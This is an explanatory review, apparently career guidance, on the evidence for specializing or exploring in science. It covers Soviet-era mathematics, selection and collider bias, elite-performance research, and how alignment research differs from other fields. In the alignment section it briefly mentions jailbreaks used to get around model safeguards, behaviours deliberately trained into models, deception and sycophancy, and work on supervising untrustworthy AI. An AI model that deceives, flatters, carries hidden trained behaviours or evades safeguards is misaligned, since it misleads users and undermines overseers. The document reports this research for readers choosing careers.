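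The study classified mathematicians as working in a fast area if their 1980s papers were concentrated in the subfields where Soviet work was strongest. It compared each person's output before and after 1989, counting each paper as one plus its number of citations. The table shows what the estimates imply for four people with the same output before the collapse, with the generalist in a slow area set to 100.

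| Output after 1989 | Slow areas | Fast areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist | 78 | 90 |
| Generalist | 100 | 64 |

Specialists fell 22% behind generalists in slow areas but moved 42% ahead in fast ones. The study's headline figure of 83% compares these two gaps (1.42/0.78 ≈ 1.83). *Creating, Fast and Slow*, INSEAD Knowledge's summary for general readers, presents the 83% as how many more papers specialists published than generalists. That is about twice their advantage in fast areas, and the study's measure includes citations, not only papers. The 83% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 23% to 174%.

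Specialists gained in both the number of papers and the citations to them, and the pattern for hit papers was similar. The gap showed no sign of opening before 1989. However, most of the change came from generalists doing worse in fast-moving areas rather than from specialists doing better.

A person choosing a topic rarely knows whether it is about to speed up. Taking the table at face value, specializing gives higher expected output only if the chance of a speed-up is above about 46%. This is a rough guide at best, because Teodoridis and colleagues caution that comparisons between slow and fast areas depend on how slow and fast those areas were, and because their sample contains established authors rather than newcomers.

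### New knowledge or new methods?

Soviet results mostly added to what Western mathematicians knew without disproving it, so a specialist could use both. The accumulated Soviet work also arrived largely in a single release, which the study followed for about a decade. The study therefore doesn't test what happens in a field that replaces its main methods every few years.

Teodoridis and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that in what Thomas Kuhn called scientific revolutions, specialists are more likely to resist the change and their skills may no longer give them any advantage. Of the studies already discussed, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* provides the closest evidence on replaced methods. It found that during the deep learning revolution, the scientists who benefited most moved selectively into new work while keeping weak connections to their earlier expertise. The Soviet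 case is therefore a good reason to specialize where knowledge accumulates quickly, but a weak one where methods go out of date, as they may in parts of AI alignment.

### When a field fills with people

Besides releasing new mathematical knowledge, the Soviet collapse led more than 1,000 mathematicians to emigrate, about a third of them to the United States. To check whether competition for jobs explained their results, Teodoridis and colleagues looked at Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, and found the same pattern. New knowledge alone therefore seems to have been enough to favor specialists.

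Competition for collaborators may still have contributed to some generalists falling behind, if colleagues preferred to work with specialists. The study's estimates imply that specialists' number of collaborators rose by about 37% relative to generalists' in fast areas and fell by about 10% in slow ones.

In the United States, where many émigrés settled, mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper. This seems to conflict with the gains of specialists in fast areas, possibly because Borjas and Doran combined specialists with generalists and included people with only one paper, who may have been more vulnerable to competition. New mathematics PhDs also faced a harder job market. Their unemployment rate reached 12% in 1991, and highly qualified recent immigrants were a leading cause, according to a survey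 by the American Mathematical Society.

Many mathematicians responded by changing fields. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) followed Americans whose first paper was in one of the ten fields with the most Soviet papers. After 1992, their likelihood of publishing outside those ten fields rose by about 12 percentage points more than the likelihood of movement in the other direction. The most prolific 1% or so generally stayed, perhaps because they gained enough from the new ideas to make up for the competition.

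Before 1992, mathematicians moving out of the ten fields for the first time had published nothing for an average of 2.3 years before their first paper elsewhere. Afterward, the average gap was 5.1 years. For people moving into the ten fields, it grew from 2.2 to 3.4 years. The delay may reflect the time needed to learn a new field, but people who were already struggling to publish may also have been more likely to leave.

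New mathematicians could avoid the crowded fields without having to switch out of one. The share of Americans' first papers that were in the ten fields fell from 32.7% in 1989 to about 22% in 2007. The share also fell elsewhere, but the American decline was 5.5 points larger. A newcomer drawn to a fast field should therefore check whether it is gaining usable results faster than it is gaining competitors.

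### A team's experience

Alnor's biomedical study measured each team's specialization and experience by adding up its members' earlier work. The table compares the predicted chance of a hit paper for teams one standard deviation below and above the mean.

| Measure | Below the mean | Above the mean | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team specialization | 4.0% | 6.2% | 55% |
| Team experience | 3.2% | 7.5% | 133% |

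Alnor also compared papers by the same team in the same year. The odds of a hit were 50% higher with the same kind of increase in specialization and 109% higher with such an increase in experience. This is good evidence that teams do better on topics they have worked on more, since fame and funding are much the same for all of a team's papers in one year.

The percentages differ mainly because the 109% is for a tenfold increase in experience and the 50% is for a threefold increase in specialization. For a threefold increase in experience, the odds would rise by about 41%, so the higher percentage doesn't show that experience matters more than specialization. Within one team and year, the two measures always rise and fall together, because experience is specialization multiplied by a number that reflects the size of the team's record. The case for experience therefore depends on comparisons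 between different teams.

Those comparisons can give a rough idea of what side work costs. Take a team whose 25 papers are all on one topic. Alnor's estimates imply the following for its next paper on that topic:

- If the team first writes 25 more papers on the same topic, the odds of a hit rise by about 16%.
- If it first writes 25 papers on something unrelated, they fall by about 11%.

More than half of the difference comes from the experience the team could have gained by staying on its topic. The 11% fall needn't mean that anyone has lost expertise. Teams with long records on other topics may include senior people who contributed little to the paper, a problem Alnor acknowledges.

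### Can a newcomer borrow breadth or depth?

A beginner can join people who already know the topic. Alnor found about the same association when counting, for each topic, only the team member with the most work on it. One expert may therefore provide much of a team's useful experience. But every author in the sample had at least three earlier papers, so the study doesn't show how much an expert helps a complete beginner.

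The pivot penalty persisted in large teams and in teams with new co-authors, so adding colleagues is not enough to remove it. What those colleagues know probably matters more. Borjas and Doran found that students of Soviet émigrés were more productive over their careers than other students at the same universities. Students whose American advisors worked in Soviet-style areas did worse, and their losses outweighed the gains of the émigrés' students. The émigrés may have attracted better students, but the contrast suggests that a newcomer to a changing field is better off with an advisor who brings the new knowledge than with one who has to compete with those who do.

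Specialists also seem to look for breadth when they need it. Teodoridis and colleagues report that in the slow areas of mathematics, specialists shifted toward working with generalists and away from other specialists. In fast areas, generalists lost generalist collaborators but kept about as many specialist ones. Most mathematicians have few co-authors, so these estimates are less reliable than those for output. Still, they suggest that a newcomer who specializes can get some breadth through collaboration.

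Beginners may help a team do more disruptive work. In *Beginner's Charm*, Kamal and Baten (2025) examined 29 million papers published between 1941 and 2020, counting authors with no earlier publications as beginners. Teams with a larger share of beginners wrote more disruptive papers in every decade and in all 19 disciplines. But the correlation was only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption.

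The way the index is calculated may explain part of this link. Beginner-heavy teams tend to cite less popular papers, so fewer later papers will cite those sources without also citing the team's paper. The paper in the earlier example would have scored 0.4 instead of 0.2 if only 10 later papers, rather than 60, had cited its sources but not the paper itself. But Kamal and Baten also found that beginner-heavy teams combined sources in more unusual ways, and their measure of this doesn't depend on later citations.

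Which colleagues are best for a beginner depends on the beginner's goal. All-beginner teams were the most disruptive, and beginners' teams were more disruptive when they worked with colleagues in their first ten years of publishing than with senior ones. Papers from beginner-heavy teams received fewer citations overall, but their most disruptive papers were often highly cited. A beginner who needs a well-cited paper to get a job may therefore do better with experienced colleagues, even if the work is less original. Kamal and Baten didn't follow beginners into their later careers, so it is unclear which kind of team gives them a better start.

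## How much of the evidence is distorted by selection and survivorship?

Most of the scientists in these studies had stayed in research long enough to build up a publication record. Studying only people who stayed in science can make a risky choice look better than it is, because the people it went badly for are missing. This is called survivorship bias, and it is one kind of selection bias. Selection bias is error that arises because the people compared differed from the start or because researchers picked them by their results.

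### An example in which breadth has no effect

Suppose 1,000 young scientists specialize immediately and 1,000 others explore first. Half of each group is highly able. Anyone who stays in research has a 20% chance of a major discovery if highly able and a 4% chance otherwise, whether or not they explored. The only effect of exploring is to make it harder to stay, especially for the less able.

| | Specialists | Explorers |
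| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly able scientists who stay | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Other scientists who stay | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Major discoveries | 60 + 8 = 68 | 40 + 2 = 42 |
| Discoveries per 100 who stayed | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Discoveries per 100 who started | 6.8 | 4.2 |

Among the survivors, explorers are 24% more likely than specialists to have made a discovery, even though exploring made nobody more creative. The difference arises because exploring drove out so many of the less able that 80% of the surviving explorers are highly able, compared with 60% of the surviving specialists. The relevant comparison for a newcomer is in the last row, where explorers did 38% worse.

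The direction of this bias depends on who leaves as well as how many, and a higher dropout rate alone doesn't create it. If the 250 surviving explorers were 150 able scientists and 100 others, their discovery rate would be 13.6%, the same as for specialists. If companies hired away the best explorers and left 100 able scientists and 150 others, the rate would be 10.4%, and exploring would look harmful.

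The bias can be much larger when success keeps people in science. Suppose there are 1,000 specialists and 1,000 explorers, and 10% of each group make an early discovery and get a permanent job. Of the rest, half of the specialists stay but only 15% of the explorers. That leaves 550 specialists and 235 explorers, including 100 from each group who made an early discovery. Among those who stayed, the early discovery rate is therefore 18% for specialists and 43% for explorers, although both groups started with the same chance.

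### Long careers in the main studies

*The Longevity of Innovation* finds that generalists stay disruptive for longer, but its curves cover only unusually long careers, those of at least 40 years. Even the first point on each curve therefore leaves out everyone who stopped publishing sooner.

Either kind of selection in the example could exaggerate the generalists' advantage. Since generalists publish less, those who kept their jobs for 40 years may have needed some other strength to make up for it. But hiring committees don't look at disruption scores, so a disruptive paper would help someone stay only if colleagues recognized its value in other ways.

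The data end in 2020, so everyone in the 40-year sample had started by about 1980, when it was easier to stay. If people leave at a constant rate, the research Taylor describes implies that about 45% of those who entered a discipline in the 1960s would stay for 40 years, compared with only 0.4% of recent entrants. Survivorship may therefore have distorted the comparison less than the 40-year requirement suggests, but these careers are a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect now.

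The study's finding that generalists rely on newer works is less exposed to survivorship bias because the sample includes 2,688,209 scientists with at least five papers, however long their careers. It still excludes people who left after one or two papers.

The hot-streak research has a milder version of the problem. It includes only scientists with at least 20 papers and ten years of publishing, a limitation Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Stable differences in ability can't produce the pattern, but some scientists who explored and then focused on one topic without success may have left before reaching 20 papers. If many did, hot streaks would be more common among the survivors who explored and then focused than among all the scientists who tried it.

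Liu and colleagues also found that the topic scientists chose to focus on was less likely than the other topics they had explored to be their most cited. This is some evidence against the idea that scientists stick with whatever has already made them famous. It doesn't rule out that scientists already knew they had a good result, since citations take years to arrive.

### Who leaves?

The size of the bias depends on how many explorers leave and how good they were. Berkes and colleagues provide some evidence on how many leave. In their biomedical data, the most interdisciplinary 1% of new scientists stopped publishing much sooner than moderately interdisciplinary ones. If each group's rate of leaving stayed constant, a sample of 40-year careers would include about 3% of the most interdisciplinary group and 25% of the moderate group. The real gap is probably smaller, because people who have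 lasted ten years are less likely to leave than beginners.

Woo and Shibayama's study of thesis topics and the study of doctoral students who had changed discipline also start with people entering research, and their results point the same way. So breadth tends to look worse in studies that begin with entrants than in studies of long careers, which is the pattern survivorship bias would produce. But the studies differ in other ways too, and a student who changes discipline before a doctorate is not much like a physicist who enters a neighboring area.

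It is harder to establish whether the explorers who leave are less able. A mathematician who leaves for a well-paid job in finance and one who can't find a position look the same in publication data. The simulation *Science Utopia?* records why each simulated researcher leaves, but all of them leave because they run out of money. Its explorers were at first more likely than other researchers to remain active, but by the tenth year only 41% were still active, compared with about 53% of the others. If real careers are similar, a study that follows people for only three or four years could miss much of the explorers' disadvantage.

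### Do slow starters recover?

Exploring usually delays a scientist's first strong results, so it matters whether people who start slowly catch up. *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2025) covers 320,564 scientists in 38 mostly rich countries, all still active in 2023 after at least 25 years of publishing. It ranks each scientist's output against that of others in the same discipline at three stages: publishing years 5–14, publishing years 15–24, and the five years up to 2023.

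Half of the scientists in the top 10% stayed there from one stage to the next, and a third of those in the bottom 10% stayed at the bottom. Very few moved between the extremes. Only 0.5% of those who began in the bottom 10% (162 people) were in the top 10% late in their careers, according to Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers ‘almost never happens’* (2026). If early and late ranks were unrelated, about 3,200 people would have done so.

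Survivorship makes even this 0.5% chance of reaching the top too optimistic for a beginner, because everyone in the study lasted at least 25 years. If half of all slow starters left before then, for instance, the chance would fall to 0.25%. Survivorship also inflates the chance of staying at the top, though probably by less. An Italian study that Kwiek and Szymula describe followed 2,883 top performers for 12 years. About 55% kept their rank for two consecutive four-year periods and 35% for three, so high performers seem to persist even when researchers don't select people for very long careers.

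These figures are less discouraging for explorers than they look. The first stage begins in the fifth year of publishing, so a student who spent four years trying several topics and then settled on one would not necessarily count as a slow starter. The study ranks people by how much they publish, not by how many topics they work on. The bottom 10% is also an extreme group. Kwiek told Times Higher Education that slightly less than half of top performers come from lower ranks, and that there is "no reason to give up research early".

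Kwiek and Szymula's results mainly show that productivity persists, though they call it "highly path-dependent". Kwiek suggests that early papers may bring grants, which may bring students and equipment. But people who are better at research would also stay near the top without that help. If early papers bring the money for later ones, publishing little while exploring does lasting harm. An able explorer should recover if early papers only reflect talent.

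Kwiek also suggests studying the few who rose from the bottom to the top, and advises others to work with more international teams, publish in more prestigious journals and perhaps move to a richer country. Testing this advice would require comparing those few with people who did the same things and stayed at the bottom. Publishing in more prestigious journals also helps by definition, because the study gives those papers more weight.

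### The popular case for starting broad

The best-known popular argument for early breadth is David Epstein's book *Range* (2019). It opens by contrasting the golfer Tiger Woods, who started as a toddler, with the tennis player Roger Federer, who tried many sports before he settled on one. Epstein also uses research on match quality, including Malamud's work on England and Scotland. That research is much stronger evidence than the stories of champions, which leave out the children who played many sports and became good at none, as well as those who started early like Woods and did not succeed.

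*What Makes a Champion?* combined 51 study reports on 6,096 athletes, including 772 of the best in the world, and concluded that early practice in several sports predicts world-class performance while early specialization doesn't. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to science, music and chess in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science* of 19 datasets and 34,839 top performers.

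One of its main claims is that early stars and adult stars are mostly different people. The figures for athletes are easier to follow with a hypothetical group of 100,000, of whom 1,000 compete internationally as juniors. Suppose 180 of those juniors and 463 of the other athletes go on to compete internationally as adults. These numbers match the review's averages:

- 82% of the juniors don't reach the international level as adults.
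- 72% of the adults had not reached it as juniors.
- Of the 1,463 people who reached it at either age, 88% did so at only one of them.

Junior stars have an 18% chance of becoming adult stars, compared with about 0.5% for other athletes. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge this difference and report that junior stars' odds are about 49 times as high. Most adult stars come from the other athletes only because that group is so much larger. The small overlap between junior and adult stars is therefore no reason for a young person to avoid early success.

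The review's more surprising claim is that people who reach the very top perform worse early on than those who fall just short. In physics and chemistry, 330 Nobel laureates had lower citation rankings early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. Another 45 German Nobel laureates were less likely to have received a scholarship as students than 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award, took longer to become full professors, and had studied or worked in more disciplines.

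In science, laureates were broader than the comparison group by 0.58 standard deviations on average. If breadth follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen laureate would be broader than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 66% of the time. The gap was similar in athletics (0.51) and somewhat smaller in music (0.39).

Güllich and colleagues propose three explanations. People who try several disciplines may find one that suits them better, they may become better learners, and they may be less likely to burn out or get stuck in something they no longer enjoy. The first explanation also appears in the economic models of job choice. But the review's measure of breadth includes other professions and hobbies such as music and crafts, so a physicist who plays the violin would count as broader even if she has worked on one problem since her doctorate.

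### How comparing the best can reverse a correlation

Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raised the main objection soon after the review appeared, noting that short players do quite well in professional basketball. Height is a huge advantage in basketball, so short players reach the professional league only if they are exceptionally skilled. Among professionals, height may then seem to matter little, or even to be associated with less skill.

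Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. A collider is something that two or more causes influence, as height and skill both influence who becomes a professional. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of quantum physics, explains that selecting cases by a collider typically makes its causes correlated even if they are otherwise independent. It treats survivorship bias as collider bias in which the collider is survival.

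The same thing could happen with Nobel Prizes. Imagine 10,000 scientists, of whom 1,000 are early stars:

1. A great discovery comes to 5% of the stars (50 people) and 1% of the others (90 people). All 140 win the prize.
2. Fame also brings nominations. Among those without a great discovery, 20% of the stars (190 people) and 1% of the others (89 people) are nominees who never win.
3. Early stars make up 36% of the laureates (50 of 140) but 68% of the unsuccessful nominees (190 of 279).

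Early stars are five times as likely as others to win the prize, but comparing laureates with nominees makes early success look like a disadvantage. If most early stars were specialists, the same comparison would make laureates look broader than nominees, even though breadth hadn't helped them win.

Michel Nivard, a social scientist quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), makes this criticism of the review. He argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population, and that the negative relationship among elite performers is just "the mechanical consequence of selection".

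That depends on how people enter the elite group. Choosing people only by their adult performance would weaken the relationship between early and adult performance but wouldn't normally reverse it. If better adult performers had on average been better when young, world champions would have been better juniors than national champions, whoever else was in the sample. A reversal requires early success to bring people into the comparison group by another route, such as the nominations in the example. Such routes are plausible. Youth academies may keep early stars in a sport after they stop improving, and a scientist with an early reputation may win a national award for work that falls short of a Nobel Prize.

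Güllich and colleagues anticipated two related objections: that differences within an elite group are too small to reveal the usual relationship, and that extreme early scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. They reply that neither would produce a negative relationship or make the same predictor work in opposite directions for juniors and adults. This reasonably answers those two objections, but collider bias can produce both patterns. Güllich and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply on that point.

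*Studying the Best Can Mislead* tests the objection with simulations and with data that follow chess players and athletes over time. Selection alone could weaken or reverse a predictor's effect, and the result depended strongly on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the study defined the elite. Güllich and colleagues also point to similar findings across sports, science, music and chess. But all four comparisons select people by success, so the same bias could affect all of them. The chess comparison also includes only 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three and nine who had ranked fourth to tenth.

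This doesn't prove that early breadth is useless. The path to a Nobel Prize may differ from the path to an ordinary successful career, as the review claims. But besides becoming a laureate or an unsuccessful nominee, most newcomers could end up with a modest career or no research career at all, and the review's data on laureates don't cover those outcomes.

### Which designs remove which biases?

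The studies in the earlier sections differ in how well they deal with selection. The table ranks the main designs from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it removes | What can still mislead | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw comparison | Nothing | Any difference between the groups | Laureates and unsuccessful nominees |
| Statistical controls | Differences that researchers measured | Unmeasured talent or ambition | Physicists with similar early records |
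| Fixed effects | All stable differences between people or teams | Luck and opportunities that change over time | Papers by the same author |
| Outside shocks | People's own choice of when to move | Other effects of the shock | Retractions, the Soviet collapse |
| Random assignment | Differences at the start, measured or not | People who drop out later, unusual settings | Course timing at West Point |

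The results change considerably further down the table. Comparing authors with themselves shrank the pivot penalty by about a quarter, and Malamud's result changed sign between comparing universities within a country and comparing countries.

The ranking is only a rough guide, because a well-chosen set of controls can be more convincing than a poor shock. For instance, only part of the fall in hit rates after a retraction can plausibly be due to changing topics. The strongest designs also tend to answer narrower questions. West Point's random assignment shows how the timing of a course affects a cadet's choice of major, but not how a scientist should spend the first five years of a career.

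Survivorship bias can affect every design in the table, including random assignment. In the example at the start of this section, specialists and explorers started out equally able, as if they had been assigned at random, but the comparison still went wrong because it left out those who quit. To avoid this, researchers must count everyone who started, recording zero discoveries for those who left without making any. Fixed effects don't help either, because researchers can compare a person's early and late periods only if that person stayed for both.

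### Biases that favor specialists

Other biases make exploration look worse than it is. Researchers are cited partly because their names are familiar, which may explain up to about a quarter of the pivot penalty. Someone who cares more about the quality of the work than its reception has reason to discount the penalty accordingly.

Studies that score papers individually also miss what scientists learn from failed attempts. Suppose each of a scientist's papers on her usual topic has a 5% chance of becoming a hit. She writes two papers on an unfamiliar topic. Neither is a hit, but she learns a method that raises the chance to 7% for each of her next 18 papers on her usual topic. She can expect 1.26 hits from the 20 papers, compared with 1.0 if she had never switched topics. But the data would show a hit rate of zero on the unfamiliar topic and 7% on the usual one, which would wrongly suggest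 that she should not have switched.

The same miscounting occurs when a scientist's new topic works out. Once that topic fills her recent record, her later successes count as papers close to her earlier work, so the benefits of switching appear as evidence for staying with one topic.

Many studies also count leaving a field as failure. This can inflate the apparent dropout rate of explorers, because some of those who left switched fields successfully and now publish outside the journals the study covers. Others found that research didn't suit them and moved to work they prefer, which models of job choice treat as one purpose of exploring.

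Survivorship can also make early specialists look more successful than they typically are. De Rassenfosse and colleagues sampled prolific researchers, so the early specialists in their data are probably mostly people whose first topic lasted or who left it in time.

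## How does alignment research differ from the fields that were studied?

Most of the evidence on scientific careers comes from physicists, mathematicians and biomedical scientists who published in journals, many for decades. Alignment is a younger field, where a leading method can fall out of favor in under two years and a newcomer's first trial may last ten weeks. AI systems also do a growing share of the research.

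### How long does a method last?

The sparse autoencoder, an interpretability method, shows how quickly alignment researchers can change direction. Interpretability researchers try to understand the computations inside a neural network. Its neurons are small units that each respond to an input with a number called an activation. They are the obvious place to start, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

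The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each one. Suppose neuron A is active for cats and cars, and neuron B for cars and dogs. Then A alone indicates a cat, B alone a dog, and both together a car, so the concept has to be read from the combination of active neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such combinations, called features, in the hope that each feature stands for a single concept.

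Anthropic (2023) argued for this approach in *Towards Monosemanticity* on the grounds that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the median neuron in the small language model Anthropic studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a language model. Some of the requests used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. For comparison, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labeled examples of a model's activations. The probes were almost perfect, even on jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. A classifier that used about 20 sparse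 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but noticeably worse on new ones.

Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders, at least for a while. They relied partly on similar results from other groups, since their own result would not have been enough. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several of the method's apparent successes with simpler tools. Smith's team still considered the method useful for investigating puzzling behavior, and warned that its fixable flaws are hard to tell from its fundamental ones.

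In 2026, researchers began to question the reason for abandoning neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built an artificial test in which they knew the true features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Cammarata, who had helped find the original example of superposition, argued that the field had misread it. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

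In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushed the model toward the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

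The return to neurons may not last either. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raises a problem of scale. In the four model families it compared across sizes, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep their predictions almost unchanged, but the number they needed rose. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, explaining one prediction could require tracking a great many of them.

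Google DeepMind's change of emphasis came 17 months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, and Cammarata's essay came 19 months after that. A doctoral student who started on sparse autoencoders in late 2023 could have seen both before graduating. But this is a single case, and it is well known partly because the method rose and fell visibly. Other alignment methods may last much longer.

### Which skills outlived the change?

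Many of the techniques used with sparse autoencoders also work on neurons, so someone who learned them on sparse autoencoders can keep using them. For example, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switch off parts of a model to see what changes, trace how one part affects another, and have AI agents write and test descriptions of what each neuron does.

Simple classifiers such as linear probes, which beat sparse autoencoders in 2025, have also held up. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

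Detailed knowledge of how to train sparse autoencoders lost value. For instance, Smith and colleagues compared several ways of adapting them to chat data, a comparison that is little help to someone who studies neurons directly. This fits Blomfield's distinction between knowledge of a topic and research skills that carry over to other topics.

Some researchers moved quickly from one approach to the next. In March 2026, on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Don’t Fight Backprop*, Tom McGrath of Goodfire discussed the shift from sparse autoencoders to the geometry of a model's activations. By November he had co-written the paper on neurons with Tigges. The approaches also overlap. In the podcast's episode *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will use different tools for different parts of a model rather than settle on one.

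The career studies might not count a change of method within interpretability as a change of topic. Zeng and colleagues group papers into topics by shared references, and papers on neurons cite many of the same works as papers on sparse autoencoders. The evidence against frequent switching therefore has little bearing on such changes.

### How far apart are the agendas?

Experimental researchers who study a model's internals, look for hidden behaviors or train models to behave better all need to run and modify language models, often the same openly available ones. Shone and Dunlap used neurons for several of these purposes, including finding behaviors that someone had deliberately trained into a model. Theoretical work relies on mathematics that an experimenter may go years without using, so moving into it probably takes more retraining than switching between experimental agendas.

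MATS is a research fellowship in AI alignment, security and governance. According to an unsigned analysis of its admissions (MATS, 2026), interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors in control and oversight, who study how to supervise AI systems that may be untrustworthy, gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. So even mentors with experimental agendas seem to look for somewhat different people. But mentors' preferences are an imperfect guide to what the work requires. In three groups of fellows, coding test scores predicted who got in but not how well mentors later rated them.

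The scoring of applications also penalized less relevant research experience. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* explains that the empirical track of the summer 2026 program multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 for experience directly relevant to the chosen mentors' work, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. Research made up half of the total score, so an applicant with equal marks on everything would lose 7.5% of the total for adjacent experience and 20% for distant experience. The program chose these multipliers rather than measuring them, but they work like a penalty for switching fields at entry.

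People can cross the gap between theory and experiments. At least 17 of the 126 people who received offers had expressed interest in both the theory and empirical tracks, though they may have been strong candidates for only one.

### How long is a trial, and who gets one?

MATS ran its autumn 2026 program for ten weeks, with a stipend of $5,000 a month. More than 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months. Even with the extension, the program is a much shorter commitment than a doctorate. In the earlier worked example, a one-year trial was worthwhile for anyone with more than 2.3 years left. For a ten-week trial, that threshold would fall to about five months, and with a full year's extension it would be about 2.8 years. The five-month figure assumes that ten weeks is enough to judge fit, which is optimistic for most research.

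A newcomer also has to wait for a trial. The autumn deadline was 16 weeks before the start date, so the wait was longer than the program. Most applicants don't get a place, as the summer 2026 figures show.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors' own review | 804 | 36% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 9% |
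| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

A rejection is weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the work. In three earlier groups of fellows, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. Applications may be more informative than this suggests, because mentors rated only accepted fellows, who differ less from one another than applicants do.

Most people who complete a fellowship seem to stay in the field. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay found a similar share among 647 people from nine fellowships. Clay warns that this figure is rough because it relied on quick judgments about which jobs counted. The dataset also covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to do so. About 11% went on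 to another fellowship, perhaps because they were exploring or couldn't find a job.

These retention rates also leave out everyone who never got a place. If 80% of the 126 people with offers stay in the field, they will make up only about 5% of applicants. Some of the others will enter by another route or on a later attempt.

The agendas a newcomer can try depend on which mentors are available. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability in its portfolio. Two equally able people who applied a few years apart could therefore have started on different agendas for reasons unrelated to how well the work suited them.

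### How much time is left?

Most scientists can expect human research to be needed throughout their careers, but some leading figures in AI doubt that this is still true. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can, before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, uses a stricter definition, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects such a system within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October.

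Suppose human alignment research stopped being useful as soon as such a system arrived, and the yearly chance of its arrival stayed constant. Legg's 65% would then give a researcher an expected horizon of about one year, too short for the one-year trial in the worked example. Hassabis's range extends both below and above the 2.3-year threshold.

However, people might still have useful research to do after AGI arrives, especially if they don't trust AI systems to check one another. Legg's estimate also leaves a 35% chance that AGI will come later, perhaps much later. Both forecasters work for a company trying to build AGI, so their views may not be typical.

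### Which parts of the research can AI already do?

AI agents already do well on alignment problems where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten such problems, including deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model. Their best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve the agents' results.

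Eight hours is a short time to develop a method, and comparing people with the agents' best attempts favors the agents. But the agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark they hadn't trained for, so the agents had not just learned to pass particular tests.

AI can also design good experiments once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. To reach the same score, the best model's experiments needed less than half as much computing time as those in the best expert attempts. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37 times the experts' efficiency.

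Models seem worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. The best model matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have been barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

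*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in more than 90,000 research proposals that models wrote using literature from 2025. The proposals resembled research published in 2026 in broad direction, but much less in specific approach. This test would give a low score to a brilliant idea that nobody else had, so it too measures similarity to human choices rather than quality.

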